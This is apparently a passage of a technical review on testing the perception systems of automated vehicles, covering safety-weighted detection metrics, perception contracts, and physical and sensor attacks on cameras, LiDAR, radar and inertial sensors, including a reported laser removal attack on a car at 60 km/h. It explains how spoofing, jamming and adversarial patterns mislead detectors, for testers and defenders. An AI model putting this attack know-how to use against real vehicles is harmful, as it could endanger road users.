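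A vehicle with a time to collision of one second scores 0.99, one with 2.5 seconds scores 0.5, and one with four seconds scores 0.01. To cover near misses, a second formula applies the same curve to the time until the two vehicles are closest, and a similar curve to their distance at that moment. It uses the larger of the two values, so either a short time or a small distance is enough for a high score. As printed, it gives 0.99 to a vehicle that will pass 30 metres away in one second, and nearly 1 to a vehicle on a collision course even if the collision is a minute away. Multiplying the two values would avoid both results.

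For pedestrians, the criticality is 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they walk in four seconds, or 5.6 metres at 1.4 metres per second. The size of the circle does not depend on the car. A car at 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop once the brakes are on, so the detector must find the pedestrian long before he enters the circle.

The researchers multiply criticality by severity, which they estimate from accident statistics. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, their formulas give a 5% chance of death and an 80% chance of serious injury, which they convert to a severity of 0.64. The final object score is:

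score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Each c is an object's criticality, and each w is its criticality times its severity. The worst object comes first. Suppose the detector misses this pedestrian inside the circle and finds two cars with criticalities of 0.5 and 0.1. If detected objects have a w of zero, the score is 1 − 10.24 / 18.1 = 0.43. Without the factors of 16 and 4, the score would be 0.60, and further correct detections would raise it faster.

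*EPSM* then combines the object score with one for lane detection. If the car has located its own lane correctly, a missed object in the next lane earns a small bonus because the car is expected to stay out of that lane. But a car that is about to change lanes needs to know about that object. Severity also rises with the pedestrian's age, so missing an 80-year-old is penalized more than missing a 40-year-old, even though the objective of not hitting anyone applies equally to both.

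### Penalising boxes that are too far away

A detector can find an object and still put it in the wrong place. If a truck 12 metres long has its rear end 20 metres ahead of the car, a box placed 2 metres too far away and one placed 2 metres too close both have an intersection over union of 10 / 14 = 0.71. But only the box that is too far away overstates the distance to the truck.

The USC score ("uncompromising spatial constraints"), which Liao and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the two boxes differently. It is the product of two parts. The first is the share of the true object, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers:

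coverage = shared area in the camera view / area of the true object in the camera view

The second compares distances from above, at the object's nearest point and at its left and right corners as seen from the car:

distance ratio = cube root of the product, over the three points, of true distance / max(predicted distance, true distance)

For the box that is 2 metres too far away, each ratio is about 20 / 22, so the distance ratio is 0.91. The box also looks smaller than the truck and covers only 83% of it, so the USC score is 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.75. The box that is too close gets the full score of 1.

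USC applies only to objects the detector has found. To include misses and phantoms, the researchers average it over objects and classes (mAUSC) and combine the result with the nuScenes score:

NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2

They checked this against driving by running detectors with automatic emergency braking in a closed-loop simulation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports how strongly each score correlated with the collision rate in that earlier test, again without signs.

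| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

By this measure, NDS leaves about 35% of the variation in collision rate unexplained, and NDS-USC about 14%. The improvement is plausible because emergency braking depends directly on the distance to the nearest surface. But in the tests by Schreier and colleagues, plain NDS reached a correlation of 0.91, so the choice of driving system can matter as much as the choice of score. Neither set of correlations covers attacks.

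USC also ignores one kind of error entirely. Once a box covers the object and is no farther away than the object, the score stays at 1 however much closer the box moves. A detector that placed every vehicle several metres too near could score well and make the car brake constantly. The 2026 paper therefore also uses a graded version of intersection over union, EC-IoU, in which the near side of the object counts for more:

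weight of a point = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 2, a point at the truck's rear end, 20 metres away, has a weight of (26 / 20)² = 1.69, and a point at its front end has a weight of 0.66. EC-IoU multiplies the shared area and the area of the true object by these weights. The weights depend only on distance, so a parked truck counts as much as an oncoming one at the same distance. Liao and colleagues list time to collision, road layout and the intentions of other drivers as possible additions.

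Training the end-to-end driving model SparseDrive with EC-IoU as an additional objective lowered its collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while its detection score, NDS, fell by about one point. Engineers who looked only at NDS would have rejected the version with the lower collision rate. The paper calls this a system-level gain, but the result comes from nuScenes recordings, where the car's plan does not change what happens next. *NeuroNCAP*, which tests such planners in dangerous closed-loop scenarios, also points out that nuScenes contains only normal driving without collisions.

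*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit based on the same idea. Its planning-aware average precision leaves out objects hidden behind others and counts a detection as a miss if it places the object's nearest surface more than 0.5 metres farther away than it really is. It matches the remaining detections to real objects by the average distance between the corners of the detected and real boxes. A companion metric accounts for computing time by comparing each detection with the object's position when the network has finished. If the network takes a tenth of a second, a vehicle crossing at 13.4 metres per second will have moved 1.3 metres.

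To test the metric, the researchers added deliberate errors to the true object data, gave it to a planner called PDM-Hybrid, and measured the planner's closed-loop driving score (1 is best) on the public nuPlan dataset.

| Error added | Average precision | Planning-aware precision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
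| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |
| Objects rotated by 30 degrees | 100 | 60.2 | 0.718 |

Ordinary average precision is almost the same in the second and third rows, although one error slightly improved the driving and the other made it clearly worse. The new metric separates them. However, it is almost equally low for errors in distant objects, even though these barely affected the driving. It also penalizes rotated objects much less than shifted ones, although the rotated objects harmed the driving most. A single limit on this metric would therefore reject some harmless errors and accept some dangerous ones.

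The fixed margin explains part of this. A shift of 0.6 metres is just over the 0.5-metre limit, so it turns nearly every affected detection into a miss, whether the object is 10 or 60 metres away.

### Limits based on what people can perceive

The metrics so far can rank detectors but don't set a passing score. Liao and colleagues mention an attempt by Mori and colleagues to derive pass/fail criteria for detectors from human perception. The idea fits the UN rules, which compare an automated car with a careful human driver. The argument is that the machine should be allowed an error if a careful driver would make one of the same size.

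A limit on perception time alone needs no planner, but it can be too strict. The driver modelled in UN Regulation 157 starts braking 1.15 seconds after a pedestrian steps out, including 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk. Limiting perception to the same 0.4 seconds allows four frames at ten frames a second. If the limit instead covers the whole response, a car that brakes half a second after its tracker confirms the pedestrian could spend 0.65 seconds on perception, or six full frames, and still brake as early as the modelled driver.

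A limit based on human vision can also be too lenient. On an unlit road, a careful driver may not see a pedestrian in dark clothing until it is too late to stop. A car that also detects the pedestrian too late would then pass, even if its LiDAR could have prevented the collision. It would fail under a limit calculated from the stopping distance, because that limit is based on what the car must avoid.

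If an attack affects only machines, the detector gets no extra allowance under the human limit. Human limits are harder to set for errors that people do not make, such as losing sight of a truck for half a second in good light. Liao and colleagues add that Mori and colleagues themselves say some of the criteria may be too complicated to use.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states the range of errors within which a particular controller is proved safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a machine that repeats the same cycle. Its state x includes quantities such as position and speed. The perception system h turns the state and the environment e (for example fog) into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and the physics f determines the next state:

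next x = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

The proof uses a set R of safe states that the machine never leaves if perception is perfect. The contract M assigns to each state a set of estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e that the contract covers, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is still in R.

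If both hold, the machine can never leave R, so it stays safe. In the stop-sign example, the controller orders braking when the estimated distance to the line falls to 23.7 metres, and the car needs 21.7 metres to react and stop. The contract allows the estimate to exceed the true distance by at most 2 metres. The car is then at least 21.7 metres from the line when the controller orders braking, so it stops in time. The 2-metre margin is also the largest overestimate the objective can tolerate.

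Choosing a useful set M is the hard part. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early work on the idea, points out that a contract is as hard to understand as the network itself if M contains exactly what the network outputs, whereas if M contains every possible estimate, the network always conforms but nobody can prove the controller safe. The paper starts from the proof that the controller is safe with perfect perception and looks for a set of estimates for which it still holds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to aircraft that use cameras to land automatically.

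Engineers can prove correctness mathematically, but they can only check conformance on data, because nobody has a complete description of how the network behaves in conditions such as fog. The guarantee therefore holds only if the network conforms, and only in the environments that experts have listed, which usually don't include attacks.

Miao and colleagues tested how much this matters. While driving, a car does not know the true state x, so it cannot look up M(x), but it can use the contract in reverse to work out which true states could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these. If the camera reports a vehicle at 25 metres and the true distance could be between 21 and 28 metres, the controller acts as if the vehicle were 21 metres away.

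The researchers learned these sets of states from data and applied them to a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead in various weather conditions. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The corrected system stayed safe in 33 of them (73%) and took on average only 2.8% longer to finish. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the true state could lie outside the learned set, so the car prepared for the wrong worst case.

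Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar method on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter landed safely on its pad with the learned error bounds, while a control algorithm without them failed. These bounds contain the true value "with high probability", which is useful against natural errors. But an attacker looks for the remaining cases, so a bound that holds in 99% of ordinary frames may fail in every frame of an attack.

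In an adversarial test, the tester can use a contract as a limit by checking whether the attack ever pushes an estimate outside M(x). If it never does, the proof guarantees that the controller stays safe in that run. If it does, the proof no longer applies, but the car may still stop, because meeting the contract is sufficient but not necessary for safety. The tester then has to drive the car under attack to find out whether it stops.

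A contract of this form applies to each frame separately. Missing the sign in a single frame leaves no distance estimate and breaks the 2-metre contract, even though the tracker would easily fill the gap. To allow up to five misses in a row, the engineers must include the tracker's memory in the state x, which makes the proof harder.

### Do these limits assume a particular planner?

A limit derived for one planner may not hold for a car with another. In the stop-sign tests by Wang and colleagues, gentler braking alone raised the violation rate under the same attack from zero to 20%. Tanaka and colleagues tested their metric with a single planner, which drove slightly better when perception placed objects too close. A planner that refuses to pass through narrow gaps might get stuck instead.

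Metrics calculated without a planner still depend on assumptions about one. USC treats an object reported too near as harmless, which is reasonable for emergency braking but not for a car that must avoid unnecessary braking. *EPSM* sets the boundary between urgent and less urgent cases at 2.5 seconds, which suits some speeds and braking rates better than others. These assumptions are harder to notice than an explicit planner, so they are harder to correct when the car changes.

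A requirement derived from the stopping distance needs fewer assumptions about the planner. The 23.7-metre limit holds for every planner that brakes at 6 metres per second squared or harder within half a second of confirming the sign. A supplier can develop the detector to meet this limit without knowing the planner, and the carmaker can test separately whether the planner reacts in time. Responsibility-sensitive safety similarly assumes a response time and a minimum braking rate instead of a particular driver.

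The drawback of a common limit is that it has to suit the slowest planner it allows. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 19.7 metres, so it could tolerate an attack that hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away, but the detector would still fail the common limit. If a software update makes braking gentler, the old limit is no longer safe. The engineers should record the assumed delay, braking rate and tracker settings next to the limit, and recalculate it whenever one of them changes.

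None of this helps with an end-to-end system that outputs no objects, because the tester can judge only its driving.

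## How does an attack on the sensor differ from an attack on the model's input?

Suppose an attacker wants a car to fail to detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. Malicious software in the car could alter the camera image before the detector reads it. The pedestrian could wear a jacket with a pattern that prevents detection. Someone at the roadside could shine a laser into the car's LiDAR to make the points on the pedestrian disappear. If any of these attacks succeeds, the planner receives data showing an empty road, and the car has the same distance to stop. But the three attacks need different access and have different physical limits, and a defence that stops one may not stop the others.

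| | Input-level attack | Scene-level attack | Sensor-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The car's software or internal data connections | A place in the surroundings, such as a sign or a wall | A line of sight to the sensor, or a position close to it |
| What the attacker controls | Any value in the data | The colour, shape and position of objects | Light, radio waves or sound that reach the sensor |
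| Main limits | Getting into the system | Distance, viewing angle, lighting and the model under attack | Aim, timing, signal strength and the sensor's design |
| How long it lasts | As long as the attacker keeps access | Until somebody removes the object, but only while it is in view | Usually until the interference stops |
| What can detect it | A check that the data have not changed since the sensor recorded them | Other sensors, a map or earlier frames | A check on the raw signal, or other sensors |

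A digital signature on each recording would reveal changes that software made afterwards, but it would not reveal an attack with a patterned jacket or a laser, because those attacks don't alter the recording. A second sensor can help against such attacks, because a pattern that confuses the camera's detector may not change the LiDAR points on the pedestrian's body. It helps less against an intruder who can alter the data from both sensors.

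*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on LiDAR and notes that inserting false points requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor, which is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle. Jamming, which overwhelms the receiver, is easier, but it usually changes the number of points abruptly, which a monitor can detect. Adversarial objects need no further effort once they are in place, but they affect only a small area and often only one type of model.

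### Where stickers and patches belong

Papers classify these attacks in different ways. Shen and colleagues call a sticker on a stop sign a physical-world attack because it changes the car's surroundings, and they use "sensor attack" only for interference that exploits the sensor's own properties. Their third group covers attacks that need internal access, such as malware or tampering with the training data.

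*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) uses "input-level" for any attack that changes the sensor data before processing. The term covers stickers, adversarial objects and fake LiDAR or radar signals, and applies to 41 of the 48 studies reviewed. The review records separately whether the attacker acted on the physical world or on the sensor.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey they have since revised, list stickers among the attacks on cameras. (This is a different group from the one that studied roadside phantoms in 2021.)

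A claim that a car withstands "input-level attacks" can refer to altered pixels, printed signs or lasers, so the tester has to check whether the attacker changed the data, the surroundings or the measurement. A translucent film with coloured spots on the camera lens looks like a sticker, but it is a sensor-level attack because it leaves the scene unchanged. A projector aimed at a stop sign changes the scene, while one aimed into the lens changes the measurement. An infrared laser reflected from a sign is a borderline case. The light falls on the scene, but the attack works because the camera records light that people cannot see.

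### A bounded change to the pixels

Research on input-level attacks usually limits how much the attacker may change each pixel:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here xᵢ is the original brightness of a pixel, x′ᵢ is its altered brightness, and ε is the limit on the change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, an attack can change a pixel from 100 to any value between 92 and 108. The limit is meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice.

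Within this limit, the attacker looks for the image that gives the detector the largest loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the truth. A common method is projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps:

next image = clip( current image + α × sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss L. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases L, then clips any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. With α = 2, the pixel in the example could go from 100 to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, its limit. Each change is tiny, but a camera image has millions of pixels, and all the changes push the detector the same way.

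Zhang and colleagues used this method in their 2021 study of roadside phantoms. As printed, their formula limits the change at each step to ε, so ten steps could add up to ten times ε. The usual version limits the total change to ε, so two studies with the same ε may have allowed very different attacks. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector and can tap into the driving system to alter its images.

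The limit is useful for comparing two detectors under the same conditions, but it has no direct physical meaning. At a distance of 40 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across covers a width of 46 metres, or about 2.4 centimetres per pixel. To reproduce the altered image outdoors, someone would have to change the brightness of every 2.4-centimetre square of road, wall and clothing separately. The squares would stop lining up with the pixels as soon as the car moved.

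The pixel attack by Zhang and colleagues makes the same change at the same positions in the left and right images from a stereo camera. No printed pattern near the car could produce this change, because two cameras mounted side by side record a nearby mark at slightly different positions. Only something infinitely far away appears at the same position in both. For their printed patch, the researchers instead shifted the pattern between the two images by an amount that fits a real distance.

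The same ε can also correspond to different amounts of light. The camera uses a shorter exposure at noon than at dusk, so changing a pixel value by 8 takes much more light at noon. A real sticker isn't bound by ε. A black stripe on a white sign can change the pixels it covers by 200 or more while leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

Mathematical guarantees have the same problem. Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output will not change as long as the input stays within a certain range. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that such proofs covered only small changes to digital images, and that extending them to physical or sensor attacks was an open problem. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list later work that certifies models combining several sensors. These proofs still apply only to the changes they specify, so the tester has to check whether a real attack would stay within those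 limits.

### How interference misleads each sensor

A LiDAR sends out a short laser pulse, measures the time t until the echo returns, and calculates the distance:

d = c × t / 2

Light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second, so the echo of a LiDAR pulse from a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from other light that arrives while it is waiting for one. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the LiDAR records a point 15 metres away. Enough such points in the right places form a phantom object. A rapid stream of pulses can also mask the real echo, so that the LiDAR loses the real point, which is a removal attack.

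Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random. Each nanosecond of error in the attacker's timing moves a false point by 15 centimetres, so if the LiDAR shifts each pulse by up to 100 nanoseconds either way, false points meant for the back of one car scatter over 30 metres. Other LiDARs give their pulses a "fingerprint" and reject echoes without it. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a paper on an attack against LiDAR-based positioning, notes that the attack requires a known scan pattern and may work less well against such sensors. These defences are incomplete, because researchers have already adapted the flooding attack to LiDARs with timing fingerprints.

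Phantom objects are also harder to fake close to the sensor, because a convincing one needs far more false points over a much wider angle. If a LiDAR measures a point every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high produces about 70 points at 40 metres, but about 4,400 at 5 metres. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider phantoms within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors.

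A camera adds up the light that reaches each pixel during the exposure, and software turns the readings into an image. Strong light can push pixels to their maximum value and hide whatever is behind the glare. If the automatic exposure adjusts to the glare, the rest of the scene becomes darker. Many cameras respond to infrared light, so an infrared lamp that nobody notices can leave a coloured spot in the image, which a detector may mistake for a traffic light.

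Most cameras read the image row by row. If reading 1,000 rows takes 20 milliseconds and the exposure is very short, a 2-millisecond flash brightens only a band of about 100 rows. Shen and colleagues list an attack on object detection that uses this effect. Sound can also make a camera's image stabiliser correct for motion that did not happen, which blurs the picture.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that combines sound with a printed pattern. The detector works normally when only the pattern is present, but makes errors when the sound also blurs the image. A car could pass separate tests of the pattern and the sound but fail when both are present.

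Automotive radar sends out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily and mixes the echo with the wave it is sending at that moment. Khan and colleagues explain that this produces a "beat" signal, from which the radar calculates distance and speed. For a stationary object, its frequency is:

beat frequency = rate of frequency rise × 2d / c

If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, a vehicle 40 metres away produces a beat of 8 megahertz. A false signal that produces a beat of 4 megahertz appears as an object 20 metres away. The radar measures speed from small changes between successive sweeps, so a false signal can also make an object appear to move at the wrong speed. A strong enough signal saturates the receiver and hides real objects.

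The attacker's signal weakens with distance, and making an object appear in the wrong direction requires precise control. The attacker must also know the radar's waveform or estimate it from earlier transmissions. Radars that vary their frequency pattern at random make this harder.

Inertial sensors measure a machine's acceleration and rotation, often from the movement of a tiny mass on springs inside a chip. Sound at the right frequency makes the mass vibrate, and the electronics record the vibration as motion of the whole machine. The computer adds up these readings to estimate speed and position, so a small constant error grows quickly:

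position error = ½ × false acceleration × time²

A false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a position error of 5 metres after ten seconds. If the sound stops then, a speed error of 1 metre per second remains, so the position error keeps growing until another sensor corrects it.

According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, attacks with sound require a source close to the sensor and precisely aligned with it. Background noise, shielding and the way the sensor is mounted can weaken these attacks. Some drones carry several inertial sensors with different resonance frequencies, so a single tone is less likely to disturb them all.

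### From a physical action to a crash

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps between successfully attacking a model and making a car dangerous. One, the "system-to-AI semantic gap", is between what an attacker can physically do and the data the model receives. For example, an algorithm may find pixel values that hide a stop sign, but the attacker still needs a sticker that makes the camera record those values.

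Researchers try to close this gap by designing patterns that work in many conditions. Instead of optimising a pattern for one image, they choose the one that minimises the average loss over many images:

best pattern = the δ that minimises the average of L(t(δ)) over all conditions t

Here δ is the printed pattern, and t(δ) is the image of it from a particular distance, angle or position. L now measures how far the detector's output is from the result the attacker wants. A pattern that works from 10 metres but fails from 30 has a poor average. The method covers only the conditions the researchers included, so others, such as heavy rain or a dirty lens, can still make the pattern fail.

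Researchers often describe a sensor-level attacker's abilities with a simple model, such as a limit on the number of false points the attacker can add to a LiDAR scan. They can then simulate many attacks without a laser. If the model allows 1,000 false points and real equipment can produce only 100, the simulated attacker is stronger than any real one.

The attacker may also lack information the attack requires. Zhang, Luo and colleagues question an attack that distorts LiDAR data with false satellite signals, because its calculations require the victim's own LiDAR scan.

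The "AI-to-system semantic gap" is the gap between a model's error and its effect on the car's behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on a camera detector may have no effect on tracking even if it succeeds in 98% of frames. For example, if a tracker runs at 30 frames a second and keeps tracking an object for two seconds after the detector loses it, the attack must hide the object in 60 frames in a row to make the tracker drop it. If the attack has an independent 98% chance of success in each frame, its chance of hiding the object for a given two-second period is 0.98^60, or about 30%.

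Engineers who alter the pixels in a closed-loop simulator learn how the resulting perception error affects driving, but not whether a physical attack could cause it. They can film a printed sign and count missed detections to find out whether the print fools the detector, but this doesn't show whether the car would stop. Wang and colleagues addressed both questions in their stop-sign study by filming printed signs and using the measured miss rates in simulated drives.

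### The System Error Propagation Graph

Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew on 121 papers about self-driving cars, ground robots and drones to develop the System Error Propagation Graph, which traces an attack across both gaps. The graph starts with a physical action, such as sending false light into a LiDAR. Arrows lead to the errors this causes in detection, tracking, prediction or planning, and then to a physical result such as braking or a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to spread.

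The graph describes each error by several attributes, three of which have the following levels:

| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The attacker can aim for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | It affects several frames, but not consistently | It occurs in every frame |
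| Intensity | It looks like an ordinary fault | It is noticeable but has limited effect | It is clearly larger than an ordinary fault |

Another attribute is the error's distance from the vehicle. A close error requires an immediate reaction, one at medium distance will affect the vehicle soon, and a far one does not directly affect it. Two yes-or-no attributes record whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

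The main rules for drawing the graph are:

- An error keeps its attributes from one stage to the next unless another rule changes them.
- If the attacker cannot control conditions that affect accuracy, such as the weather, precision is medium at most.
- If the attack works in fewer than 90% of frames, continuity is medium at most.
- Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high.
- Prediction can turn a medium-distance error into a close one.
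- An attack on prediction needs high continuity and an error that changes over time.
- If the car combines several sensors, the error passes on only if it dominates the combined result.
- A collision or braking requires a close error and a moving vehicle.

An attacker can try to make a car brake hard by creating a phantom object in its LiDAR data. The direct way is to place the phantom just in front of the car. The last rule requires the error to be close to the car, but close phantoms are the hardest to create, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this method impractical with many current sensors.

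An attacker can instead create a moving phantom at medium range. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a phantom vehicle appears 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the side of the car's path. If the phantom stays there, the car can drive past. But if it moves towards the path at 1.5 metres per second, the car predicts that the phantom will enter the path in 1.3 seconds, and the car would reach the same spot in 1.4 seconds. To stop before that spot, the car has to brake immediately at about 4.8 metres per second squared. The attack therefore makes the car predict an imminent collision without placing any false points near it.

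The rules follow the same sequence. If the phantom appears in 80% of frames, its continuity is medium. The tracker fills the gaps, which raises the continuity to high. Because the phantom is also moving, it can now cause a prediction error, which changes the phantom's distance from medium to close, and the planner then brakes.

The attack requires a continuous, moving phantom. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say that existing techniques can produce one, but they also give reasons why the attack may fail. The driving system Apollo smooths each object's path before prediction and may not predict the motion of slow objects. Earlier attacks also targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

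A camera that shows an empty road could also lead the car to reject the phantom. The graph is based on the assumption that the LiDAR overrides the camera in such a conflict. Of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four on a system that combines several sensors, so there is little evidence for that assumption.

The rule about tracking does not fit removal attacks, because the tracker can remember an object after the attack hides it. According to the survey, these attacks therefore need high continuity. A tester should not assume that tracking raises the continuity of every error.

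Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested some new attack paths on nuScenes recordings. In one experiment, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system no longer predicted where the vehicle was going. In another experiment, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and a detector that combines camera and LiDAR missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The researchers inserted these errors into recorded data, so the experiments don't cover the physical attack or the car's reaction.

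Fifteen security experts each checked the graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The experts judged whether the graphs matched the papers, not whether a real car would behave as predicted. An attack that works in 40% of frames can also have the same continuity as one that works in 85%, although their chances of success may differ greatly. The graph is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but it cannot supply an attack success rate.

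### What the tester has to specify and record

An attack budget sets how strong an attack the car must withstand. For a physical attack, even a printed patch, the budget has to be in physical units, not pixels. With the camera described earlier, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels corresponds to a poster 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres, but only 30 centimetres wide at 10 metres. A simulator that keeps the patch at 50 pixels throughout the approach is testing a poster that shrinks as the car gets closer.

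| Attack | What the budget should specify |
|---|---|
| Printed pattern | Size in centimetres, position, range of viewing distances and lighting |
| Light into a LiDAR | Number of false or missing points, the angle they cover, distance to the source and duration |
| Light into a camera | Brightness at the lens, colour, direction and duration |
| Radio signal into a radar | Signal strength at the antenna, direction and duration |
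| Sound at an inertial sensor | Sound level at the sensor, frequency range and duration |

In simulation, the tester needs measurements that link these quantities to changes in the data, such as how many points a LiDAR of this type loses when the light source is 10 metres away. The result applies only to similar sensors, because a LiDAR with random pulse timing may lose far fewer points.

A detector's robustness to small pixel changes is not evidence that the car withstands spoofing. Even a LiDAR detector that finds every real car will report a false one to the planner if the spoofed points look like a car, because the error is in the measurement, not in how the detector interprets it. Similarly, a more robust camera model cannot restore the part of an image that glare has wiped out.

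A sensor attack can still depend on the model, because some attacks exploit weaknesses in LiDAR detectors to create a phantom object from only a few points. A detector without those weaknesses forces the attacker to add more points. To show that a detector does this, engineers have to test it with added points that stay within the attacker's physical limits, not with slightly altered pixels.

Finally, the tester must record the true scene independently of the sensor under attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes how jamming turns a LiDAR scan into near-random noise, in which real and false points are indistinguishable. The tester then cannot recover the pedestrian's position from that scan. A well-made phantom causes an error that is harder to notice. If the people labelling the recording see 70 points in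 the shape of a car, they may draw a box around them, and the test will then count the phantom as a correct detection.

The satellite receivers suggested earlier for measuring distance are suitable when the attack targets a LiDAR or a camera. If the attack uses false satellite signals, these receivers may be wrong by the same amount as the car's own receiver, and the recorded distances will look normal. The tester then needs another distance reference, such as surveying instruments at fixed points beside the track. The reference's clock must also match the car's, because at 50 km/h a tenth of a second's difference shifts the car's recorded position by 1.4 metres, more than the one-metre limit in the pedestrian test.

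## What have physical attacks achieved against moving vehicles and commercial products?

Researchers have used a laser to make an automated vehicle drive into an obstacle at walking pace, and printed patterns to make a production car miss a stop sign in every run. The fastest tests, at 40 and 60 km/h, took place in simulation or with a person driving. Studies define success differently, from a pedestrian going undetected in one frame to a symbol missing from a dashboard, so the published rates are not directly comparable.

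### A laser aimed at a car travelling at 60 km/h

Earlier studies had attacked LiDARs that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used a device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light the LiDAR emits and turns to follow it. They placed the device beside a straight, flat private road, with a pedestrian standing 10 metres from it and 2 metres from the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the device and the pedestrian, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The device's laser could reach the car from 110 metres away.

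The removal attack floods the LiDAR with pulses that mask the real echoes. Sato and colleagues counted the attack as successful when the detector did not report the pedestrian. They tested two recent LiDARs, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128. The AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, which rejects echoes that lack the right timing. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attacked runs were at 60 km/h.

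| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, benign | AT128, attacked | AT128, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

Sato and colleagues compare these results with a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, which excludes reaction time. Under the assumptions of the earlier stop-line calculation (braking at 6 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second and a margin of 2 metres), the car must confirm the pedestrian while it is at least 33.5 metres away. The attack on the Horizon hid him completely up to that point. A car that first detected him at 20 metres would hit him at about 42 km/h.

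The result for the AT128 is less clear. Between 40 and 33.5 metres, a LiDAR that scans ten times a second completes about four scans. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 87% of scans, and the misses are independent, it finds him at least once in 43% of approaches but three times in a row in fewer than 1%. The outcome would therefore depend on the tracker's settings. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed him about as often without the laser, so the 50% miss rate there is not evidence that the attack worked.

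Speed made little difference to the results, which suggests the device could follow a fast car. But a person was driving and the pedestrian stood beside the lane, so the attack could not have caused a collision.

The researchers also created a phantom wall in the data of an older LiDAR on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The LiDAR recorded an average of 1,016 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall's supposed position, and 248 at 50 to 60 metres. The test measured only the number of points, not whether a detector reported a wall or a car braked for it.

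### A collision at walking pace

Sato and colleagues ran the closed-loop tests on a small automated vehicle controlled by the open driving system Autoware. It carried the older LiDAR and detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. An inflatable dummy the size of an SUV stood in its path. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before the dummy when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under the removal attack.

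The low speed made aiming easier, but it also meant the laser had to hide the dummy for longer. At 5 km/h, a vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs less than a metre to stop. The attack therefore had to work almost until contact, whereas at 60 km/h it could end 30 metres away and still cause a collision.

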